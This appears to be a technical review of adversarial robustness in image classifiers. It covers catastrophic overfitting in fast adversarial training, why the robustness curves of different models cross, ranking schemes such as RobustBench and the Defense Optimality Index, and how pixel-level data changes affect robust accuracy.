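Training with ten-step PGD takes eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one to update the network, while training with FGSM takes two. But at larger budgets, FGSM training often produces a network that resists only FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

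In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. It classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.3%, so the FGSM perturbations raised its accuracy. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise. This is less likely to happen at small budgets, because the loss is often close to linear near an image, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

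The collapse can come abruptly as the training budget increases. In the 2022 experiments, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack when the training and test budgets were both 6/255, and 0% when both were 8/255. The budget at which the collapse happens also depends on the architecture. VGG-16, a different type of network, kept 44.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255.

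In June 2026, Teymourian and colleagues compared four fast training methods at larger budgets. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, apparently at the budget used in training.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 43.33% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
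| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

MultiGrad shows no sign of collapse up to 12/255, but at 16/255 it has no robustness, despite a clean accuracy of 74.87%. ATAS has low averages at 12/255 and 16/255, with standard deviations of 9.6 and 6.3 points across runs, so some runs probably collapsed further than others. The two methods that kept their robustness at 16/255 have the lowest clean accuracies, 61% and 68%. High clean accuracy after training at a large budget is therefore a reason to check for collapse. The robustness figures come from PGD alone, which is enough to prove the collapse but may overstate the robustness of the other methods.

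A curve measured with FGSM can reveal the problem. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network at five budgets. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. The rise from 3/255 to 5/255 means that FGSM is missing errors at 5/255. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% at all five budgets.

Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern "epsilon overfitting". FGSM always takes a step of the same length, so training only uses points at that distance from the image. The network can learn to classify those points correctly while still misclassifying points closer to the image. FGSM steps past these closer points, but PGD takes shorter steps and reaches them. Their method, SORA, randomises the step length and shortens it when the loss surface is strongly curved.

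The collapse also happens suddenly during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the weights saved every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions, as their cosine similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

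Pan also tested why training doesn't reverse the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness, so reducing the loss does little to move the weights back. Resetting the weights to the average whenever robustness dropped on held-out images prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs with a modified training method, though not with plain FGSM training.

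The images with the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit tended to become vulnerable first, and a second training run largely reproduced this order. A weak attack would have missed the collapse, during which accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps can't cross the permitted interval at 8/255, and the network had also begun to mask its gradients.

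*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern that reveals the true class, and that the network learns to use it. One of their collapsed networks had 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0% under both PGD and AutoAttack. Their account explains why FGSM can raise accuracy. However, they also found that the perturbation directions for different classes overlapped after the collapse, which would be unexpected if each class had an obvious pattern of its own.

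### Training with more than one budget

Mixing several training budgets might improve the whole curve if each budget suits a different part of it. Hou and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10 by drawing the budget at random during PGD training. Accuracy was higher than with a fixed training budget of 8/255 on clean images (87.6% against 84.1%) and under attack at 4/255 (67.0% against 65.7%), but lower under attack at 8/255 (39.2% against 43.1%). The result resembles training at 4/255 alone, with slightly lower clean accuracy (87.6% against 88.5%) and better accuracy at 8/255 (39.2% against 36.6%). The comparison uses only PGD attacks.

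Their main proposal is a network that takes the budget as an additional input and adjusts its internal features to match it. It had 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, better than the fixed-budget network on both. But the two figures come from different settings of the network, so they do not lie on the curve of a single classifier. A defender would have to know the size of the attack before choosing the setting. With the setting fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.4%.

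The advantage at 8/255 also disappears under a stronger attack. AutoAttack reduced the new network's accuracy to 25.3% and that of the ordinary network trained at 8/255 to 31.3%. For the wide versions, the figures were 24.5% and 37.5%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-budget network under every attack.

Other methods choose a separate budget for each image. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets the budget according to the network's confidence on the image, and adjusts the training labels according to whether the current prediction is right. The paper reports that this prevents catastrophic overfitting and reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images.

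## Why do the curves of different models cross, and how should models be ranked?

Two curves cross when one model makes fewer errors at small budgets and the other makes fewer at large ones. The Gaussian formula for linear classifiers gives an example. Suppose each input has one strong feature, with a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and 100 weak features, with means of 0.1 and −0.1. The noise in every feature has a standard deviation of 1. One classifier weights each feature by its mean, and the other uses only the strong feature. Their robust errors under ℓ∞ are Φ((12ε − 5)/√5) and Φ(ε − 2).

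| Classifier | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights every feature by its mean | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 26.6% | 99.9% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 15.9% |

Again, the weak features improve accuracy on clean inputs but give the attacker 100 more values to shift. Relative to the noise in each score, the same budget moves the score of the classifier that uses them more than five times as far as the other classifier's. The curves cross at ε = 0.054, where both classifiers get 2.6% of inputs wrong.

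Plotting attack success rate instead of robust error removes the crossing. Both success curves start at zero, and the strong-feature classifier's curve is lower at every positive budget. The crossing also disappears under ℓ2, where the robust errors are Φ(ε − √5) and Φ(ε − 2), so the classifier that uses all the features is better at every budget. Changing the norm stretches each linear classifier's curve by a different factor, which can create a crossing or remove one. Risse and colleagues describe two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

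### Curves that cross on demand

The curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, a data distribution and two classifiers exist for which one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

Their proof puts all the data on a line, and five points can illustrate it. Two points of class 0 lie at −5.5, one point of class 1 lies at 4.5, and two more lie at 6.5. Classifier A assigns everything from −4 upwards to class 1, and classifier B does so from 4 upwards. Both label all five points correctly. Only class 0 points lie near A's threshold and only class 1 points lie near B's, so one can shape each curve separately by moving the points of one class.

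| Classifier | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (threshold at −4) | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| B (threshold at 4) | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A is better at a budget of 1, B at 2, and A again at 3. Adding more points produces more crossings. The theorem shows that results at a few budgets can never determine how models rank at the budgets in between. It doesn't show that real models behave like this, and these two are poor classifiers, because a threshold at 0 would make no errors at any of the three budgets.

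### Crossings on CIFAR-10

The curves of real models also cross, though less dramatically. Risse and colleagues used PGD to attack five small convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The networks had the same architecture but were trained differently. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. MMR adds a penalty on small margins, and its "universal" version penalises small ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins together. The table gives the networks' robust error.

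| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR, universal | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, although it trails universal MMR there by only 0.01, which could be mostly rounding. Its crossing with KW is much clearer, because it leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 11 at 4/255. Interpolation puts that crossing at about 2/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so an author could truthfully report either adversarial training or KW as better.

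The curves probably cross because, as in the Gaussian example, one model has lower clean accuracy but a flatter curve. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a network trained with Wong and Kolter's approach had only 66.3% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for one trained with PGD. Changing the training budget alone can have the same effect. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, the curves of the networks trained at 4/255 and 12/255 crossed just above a test budget of 4/255.

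A flat curve doesn't always mean a classifier is good. A classifier that gives every MNIST digit the same label has a flat curve, with about 90% error at any budget. At ε = 0.2, PGD raised the error of Hummel and colleagues' undefended network to 94%, so ranking by error at that budget would place the same-label classifier above it.

### Architecture and size

Adversarial training can also produce constant classifiers like this one when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. When they trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3, the smallest networks learned to give every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Their explanation is that an accurate boundary only has to separate the images, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of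 permitted perturbations around each image, which may take a much more complicated surface.

More capacity helped less on CIFAR-10. Making the network ten times as wide let it fit the adversarial training examples almost completely, cutting the loss on them from 1.11 to 0.02, but raised accuracy under PGD on test images by only 2.1 points.

Cubuk and colleagues asked whether larger networks are more robust because of their size or because they are more accurate. They used an automated search to generate 9,360 architectures, trained each briefly on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and measured accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under attack correlated only weakly with the number of parameters and strongly with clean accuracy. But even among architectures with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned 22 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

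A second search, which used PGD in training, found a 3.5-million-parameter network that did better under PGD than a 4.9-million-parameter network from a search for clean accuracy alone. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 50.1%, about the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, and its accuracy on clean images was nearly six points higher. The comparison with the wide network used only seven PGD steps. Increasing the steps to 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and the searched network might have lost more or less than that. The correlations are weaker evidence still, because they come from a one-step attack on networks trained for only ten passes through the data.

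Newer experiments show a clearer advantage for larger networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, each adapted to six small image collections by adversarial training at 4/255. The tests covered clean images, common corruptions such as blur, and AutoAttack under three norms. After full retraining, the best large network (80–90 million parameters) averaged 66% accuracy across these tests, the best medium one (25–30 million) 55%, and the best small one (5–10 million) 53%. The winner on every collection was convolutional. However, the best large network had also been pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet than the best small one, and the averages mix results on attacked and ordinary images.

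Increasing a network's size helps make it robust, but a large network with too little training can be less robust than a smaller one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on CIFAR-10-like images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from model size and training data. The formulas implied that the leading model of the time, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about one percentage point higher than the leading model. They also estimated that halving the size of an optimal model requires only about 10% more training computation.

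*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the paper measures success with random perturbations, masks and image corruptions. None of these searches for the nearest error, so the trend may not hold for PGD.

Most of these comparisons use one budget per norm, so they show which architecture's curve is higher at that budget but not whether that curve is also flatter.

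### Ranking at a fixed budget

RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public ranking, also uses one budget per norm for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and for ImageNet it is 4/255 under ℓ∞. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submission themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures. If another attack finds more errors, they list that result as well. They mark models trained on extra data, which have a clear advantage.

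There is a good case for this design, because researchers' tests of their own models had often been too favourable, and one carefully measured point is more informative than a whole curve from a weak attack. Using one budget also takes much less computation, since AutoAttack has to run again for every additional budget. If the budget is common to all models, developers can train for the test that will be used. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticised for testing models against attacks they hadn't been trained to resist and for using excessively large perturbations.

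Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks at 8/255 can sometimes change an image's true label, although the standard budgets are meant to be too small for that. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images attacked with AutoAttack, an accuracy of 73.7%. After three team members and GPT-4 tried to label those 2,629 images, the team classed 727 as invalid because they were too ambiguous or misleading. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy would be 79.5%.

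Three colleagues are a small panel, so the correction is rough, but it is larger than most gaps between leading models. It would be hard to apply to a ranking because AutoAttack produces different images for each model. An image that becomes invalid in an attack on one model may stay clear in an attack on another, so removing the invalid images separately for each model would mean comparing models on different test sets.

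### How much the ranks move

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested how much the ranking of robust models depends on the perturbation budget. They ranked 30 published models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using AutoAttack at ten budgets on 1,000 images each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two ranks.

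Ranks exaggerate small differences. At 8/255, for example, the first- and second-placed CIFAR-10 models have 67.9% and 67.8% accuracy, a difference of one image in 1,000. At very large budgets, where most models' accuracy is close to zero, a few images can change much of the ranking.

Some of the changes are large, though. Scionis and colleagues name each model after its first author. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the Wang model, trained for ℓ∞, has 70.3% accuracy, and the Maini model, trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, has 58.9%. But their curves cross at a larger budget, beyond which the Maini model is more accurate.

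Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose curves cross beyond the standard budget. These are the ImageNet models Chen and Rodriguez-Munoz, which have 45.3% and 54.1% accuracy at 4/255. One crossing can't move ten models by two ranks each, so if that count is right, most of the reordering must happen below 4/255, where clean accuracy matters more, or among near-ties. The ℓ∞ ranking would then be fairly stable for anyone who cares only about attacks at or above the standard budget.

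### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference budget. For each image x and model f, their combination of attacks finds the smallest successful perturbation, of size d(x; f). The largest of these distances over all the models in the pool is

d_def(x) = max over f of d(x; f)

The curve built from these distances is the "defence frontier". It belongs to an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model is on that image. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, compares the area under a model's curve of robust accuracy (AUREC) with the area under the frontier:

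DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC_def

Both areas run from a budget of zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. Each area equals an average distance, so the index is the model's average distance divided by the frontier's. Suppose the distances for three images are 2, 4 and 6 for one model and 5, 3 and 1 for another, which average 4 and 3. The frontier takes the larger distance for each image, 5, 4 and 6, which averages 5. The models' indices are therefore 4/5, or 80%, and 3/5, or 60%.

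The index ranks models by average distance. Its value depends on the pool of models, as Scionis and colleagues warn, but the ranking does not. Every model's area is divided by the same number, so adding a model can lower all the other scores but can't change their order.

The average gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the frontier, including budgets that nobody may care about. The next table shows how different the result can be from a ranking at 0.5. (The pool has two Gowal models, and this is the one with the higher index under ℓ∞.)

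| Model | Trained for | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 (ℓ2) | DOI under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 54.2% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 60.4% |

The Gowal and Jiang models have almost the same accuracy at 0.5, but their indices differ by nearly 20 points. The Maini model is more than 11 points less accurate than the Wang model at 0.5 but scores slightly higher on the index, because its accuracy falls more slowly at larger budgets. Neither column alone shows both facts. On these figures, a defender worried about perturbations of 0.5 or less should prefer the Wang model, whatever its average.

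The index also gives reason to doubt the count of ℓ∞ crossings. If one model has higher accuracy at the standard budget but a smaller area under its curve, the two curves must cross somewhere. This happens in four ImageNet pairs under ℓ∞. For instance, the Rodriguez-Munoz model has higher accuracy at 4/255 than one of three models labelled Singh (54.1% against 51.3%) but a lower index (75.0% against 79.5%). On CIFAR-10, the Cui model has higher accuracy at 8/255 than the Gowal model (67.9% against 66.7%) but a lower index (83.8% against 87.7%).

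These scores don't show whether the curves cross below or above the standard budget of 8/255. Scionis and colleagues reported a single crossing above it. For that count to be right, the Gowal model would have to gain its whole advantage below 8/255, with a sizeable lead at small budgets followed by a deficit at 8/255. These curves seem more likely to cross at a larger budget, so there may be more than one crossing above 8/255.

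### Trained for one norm, tested under another

A model's rank depends on the norm at least as much as on the budget. The table gives the ranks of seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by their index under each norm.

| Model | Trained for | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Wang | ℓ∞ | 12 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Rade | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
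| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong (TRADES) | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

When models are ranked under ℓ∞, the top 11 are all models trained for ℓ∞. The best of them, the Gowal model, keeps 66.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. The Jiang model keeps 35.7% at the same ℓ∞ budget and 51.7% at the same ℓ1 budget. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve colour values across their whole range, which is about 32 times as far as 8/255 allows for any one value. Training within the ℓ∞ budget never includes such a large change to a single value.

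The two Rade models give the cleanest comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same work and differ mainly in training norm. The ℓ2 version ranks far higher under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, while the ℓ∞ version ranks three places higher under ℓ∞. The Maini model, which was trained for several norms, did well under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but ranked only 15th under ℓ∞.

Training for the same norm as the attack does not always give a better result, however. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with MMR and adversarial training, and the network trained for ℓ∞ did better even under ℓ2 than the one trained for ℓ2. The training budgets probably explain this. The ℓ2 network had a budget of 0.1, while the ℓ∞ network's budget appears to have been 2/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43.

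The ten ImageNet models were all trained for ℓ∞, and their order changes less from one norm to another. The three Singh models are among the top four under every norm. A ranking under one norm may therefore be a reasonable guide to the ranking under another only when the models were trained for the same norm.

### What a comparison should report

Risse and colleagues recommend whole curves as the standard way to compare models. The curves should come from the same images and attack settings. If they cross, the budget at the crossing is the most useful number to report. It needs an uncertainty range, because when two curves are nearly parallel, a change of one percentage point in either can move the crossing a long way. The norm and perturbation budget used to train each model should be reported with its curve, since they explain many of the crossings. Claims about architecture also require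 reporting the number of parameters, the training data and the computation.

Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences can depend on the number of attack steps as well as the budget. An apparent crossing may therefore only mean that the attack failed on one model, so the attack needs checking on every model. Even with a good attack, accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and comparing two upper bounds can't prove which model is more robust. If PGD leaves one model with 50% accuracy and another with 55%, proving that the second is more robust would require a certificate that it keeps more than 50% under any attack within the budget.

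A single score is still useful for choosing a model if its weights match the expected use. In the Gaussian example, suppose that some inputs are attacked at ε = 0.1 and the rest are clean. The strong-feature classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if more than 39% of inputs are attacked. If the attacks are at ε = 1 instead, this threshold falls to 1.2%.

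## Why does the same training method give different curves on different data sets?

With PGD adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget. Without an attack, the best networks for the two data sets differ in accuracy by less than three percentage points. The comparison can't show what makes CIFAR-10 harder to defend, because its images differ from MNIST's in content, colour, size and many other ways.

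Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed only the pixel values of the pictures, in ways that left the objects recognisable. They trained new networks on each altered version of a data set and tested them on the same version.

### Saturated, smoothed and edge-detected images

Saturation pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

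x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher levels increase the contrast, and p = ∞ turns every pixel value into 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. Level 1 lowers the contrast and moves 0.6 to 0.52.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. Ding and colleagues used ten-step PGD at 8/255 for both training and testing.

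| Saturation level | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Full saturation raises the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while its clean accuracy falls only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Ding and colleagues quote these end figures for level 16, but their table lists them under full saturation, where the ordinarily trained network's accuracy has also fallen by nearly 15 points. Level 16 is a fairer comparison because the ordinarily trained network still reaches 92.9% there, so the images have kept most of their information. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy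 is already 79.4% at that level. PGD overturned 49.4% of this network's correct answers on the original images and 0.6% at level 16.

Network size affects robust accuracy much less than image saturation does. With a network one-sixteenth as wide, robust accuracy was 35.0% on the original images and 69.2% on the fully saturated ones.

Ding and colleagues altered MNIST in the opposite direction, by smoothing. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours and used the average wherever it was larger than the original value, which kept the ink dark but gave the strokes grey edges. At a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 89.6% with averages over 5 × 5 pixels and 83.1% with 8 × 8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 instead raised robust accuracy to 98.1%. Ordinary networks had between 98.5% and 99.3% clean accuracy on all these versions, so the changes hardly made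 the task itself harder.

A data set can be harder to classify but easier to defend. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, leaving only black-and-white outlines. With ordinary training, accuracy was 92.7% on the full pictures and 88.3% on the outlines. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 81.2% on the full pictures and 87.2% on the outlines, and robust accuracy was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines.

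Milder changes to the data, such as gamma correction, also matter. Photographers use gamma correction to adjust exposure, and it replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. Ding and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.6, which brightens CIFAR-10 images, to 1.4, which darkens them. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. They published these results only as a chart. Two collections of similar photographs taken with different camera settings could therefore give quite different robustness figures for the same training method.

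Gamma correction changes how much of the difference between two pixels an attacker can cover with a fixed budget. Two dark pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.10 apart in the original image but 0.08 apart with γ = 1.4, so the same budget covers a larger share of the difference.

### An invertible change can ruin robustness

If a change to the images is invertible, so that the originals can be recovered exactly, it does not affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier can undo the change and then apply the best classifier for the originals. It can still affect robust accuracy, because the attacker perturbs the altered image, and undoing the change may turn a small perturbation into a large one.

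Ding and colleagues give an example in which the robust error goes from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Each input is a random point in the d-dimensional unit cube, and its class depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the most accurate classifier's answer only for points whose first coordinate is within ε of ½, so that classifier has a robust error of 2ε.

An invertible map then rearranges the cube so that the class depends on whether the average of all the coordinates exceeds ½. A perfect classifier still exists. But the average of many random numbers is nearly always very close to ½, and an attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε shifts the average by ε as well. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is now at least

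1 − 1 / (4dε²)

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% before the rearrangement and at least 91.7% after it.

This result applies to the most accurate classifier, which isn't necessarily the most robust. On the rearranged data, a classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of only 50% at any budget. Establishing limits that no classifier can beat requires a separate argument.

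### Why rounding explains much of the saturation result

Thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network could explain much of the robustness on saturated images. On the 0–255 scale, the values nearest the midpoint are 127 and 128. Saturation at level 16 moves them to about 0.25 and 0.75 on a 0–1 scale and leaves no values in between. An attacker with a budget below 0.25 can't push any value across the midpoint, so a classifier that first rounds every value to 0 or 1 removes the perturbation completely.

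The rounded image is the same as the fully saturated one, on which Ding and colleagues' ordinary network had 80.3% accuracy. Rounding followed by that network would therefore have a robust accuracy of 80.3% at every budget below 0.25 on the level 16 images and below 0.125 on the level 8 images. PGD training did slightly worse at 8/255, reaching 79.4% at level 16 and 78.1% at level 8.

The clean accuracies fit the same explanation. From level 4 upwards, the adversarially trained networks stay close to 80%, even where ordinary networks reach about 93%. The adversarially trained ones may have learned something like rounding, which discards the intermediate pixel values that ordinary networks use. Rounding does not protect against attacks on the original images, because a budget of 8/255 can push any pixel value between 120 and 135 across the midpoint.

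When every pixel is black or white, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 0.5. Ordinary networks with a rounding step would keep 98.5% accuracy on binarised MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 88.3% on the clothing outlines, again a little better than adversarial training did. Smoothing the images makes them easier to attack because it creates grey pixels, which an attacker can make lighter or darker.

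A weak attack can't account for the high figure on binarised MNIST, because Ding and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's certified training to prove that one network's robust error there was at most 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%. That bound is probably loose, since the PGD-trained network's measured error there was 4.9%.

### The volume open to the attacker

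One of two other explanations that Ding and colleagues tested is that saturation leaves the attacker less room, because a pixel value at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which halves its usual interval. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the halvings multiply, so the volume of the region open to the attacker is on average smaller by a factor of about 2^2,990 for fully saturated images than for the originals.

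Ding and colleagues rejected the explanation that networks are more robust on saturated images because the pixel limits of 0 and 1 leave PGD a smaller volume to search. If it were right, letting PGD go beyond those limits should have removed the advantage. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 96.1% on binarised MNIST, and it moved by 0.3 points or less on the other versions. Volume is also a poor measure of an attacker's power, because harmful perturbations lie in particular directions and most of the extra volume is of no use.

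### The distance between classes

Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart, so a decision boundary could have larger margins on both sides.

Ding and colleagues measured inter-class distance by computing each image's average ℓ2 distance to the nearest 10% of images in other classes, then averaging the smallest tenth of these values for each class. This distance rose with saturation and fell with smoothing, and it correlated strongly with robust accuracy. The original MNIST digits were an exception, since they had a smaller inter-class distance than the most lightly smoothed digits but were slightly more robust.

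Ding and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing data sets with equal inter-class distances. They reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST, moving every value proportionally towards 0.5, until their inter-class distances matched that of a smoothed version.

| Inter-class distance (ℓ2) | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, reduced contrast | Binarised MNIST, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
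| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The percentages are robust accuracies at a perturbation budget of 0.3. They differ by up to nine points between data sets with the same distance, so the distance alone can't explain the differences.

Part of the trouble is that the distance uses ℓ2 while the attack uses ℓ∞. Two images that differ by 1 in 49 pixels are 7 apart in ℓ2, and so are two images that differ by 0.25 in all 784. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can turn one image of the second pair into the other, but can't do this with the first pair. The binarised digits resemble the first pair. Even after the largest reduction in contrast, their two pixel values are 0.79 apart, too far for an attacker with a budget of 0.3 to make them indistinguishable.

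Ding and colleagues chose ℓ2 because the ℓ∞ distance between two of their images is nearly always close to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is more informative for the closest pairs. Risse and colleagues computed the distance from each example to the nearest example of another class, and the table gives the smallest and largest of these distances under ℓ∞.

| Data set | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 1.00 |
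| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Human activity (phone sensors) | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.62 |

An attacker has to change at least one pixel almost from black to white to turn any of these MNIST digits into one of another class. For the closest pair of traffic signs, a change of 0.07, or 18/255, is enough. Risse and colleagues conclude that a budget of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST and impossible for the traffic signs. The conflict already begins at half the distance between two images, because an attacker can reach the midpoint from either one and the classifier can give it only one label. For the closest traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255, slightly more than the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

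Each of these minimums depends on a single pair of images, and they shrink as the sample grows. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images from most of the data sets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched the full training sets and found minimums of 0.74 for MNIST and 0.21 for CIFAR-10 (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*).

Yang and colleagues' figures are also good evidence against distance as the main cause. The smallest distance between classes is about 7 times the usual budget for both MNIST (0.1) and CIFAR-10 (8/255), yet adversarial training works far better on MNIST, even at a budget of 0.3. For Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, the smallest distance is 36 times the budget.

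A large distance between photographs may mean only that the data set is sparse. Two photographs of different dogs are also far apart pixel by pixel, because the background, pose and lighting differ. The classifier has to place the boundary between classes somewhere in the large empty regions between examples, and the distances are a poor guide to how hard that is.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) does find a link between distance and vulnerability in a wider comparison. It covers six networks trained on seven medical and four ordinary image collections, each reduced to two classes. The paper defines "label sharpness" as one divided by the smallest ℓ2 distance between differently labelled images in a sample of 1,000. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical collections, where a small tumour can change the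 label.

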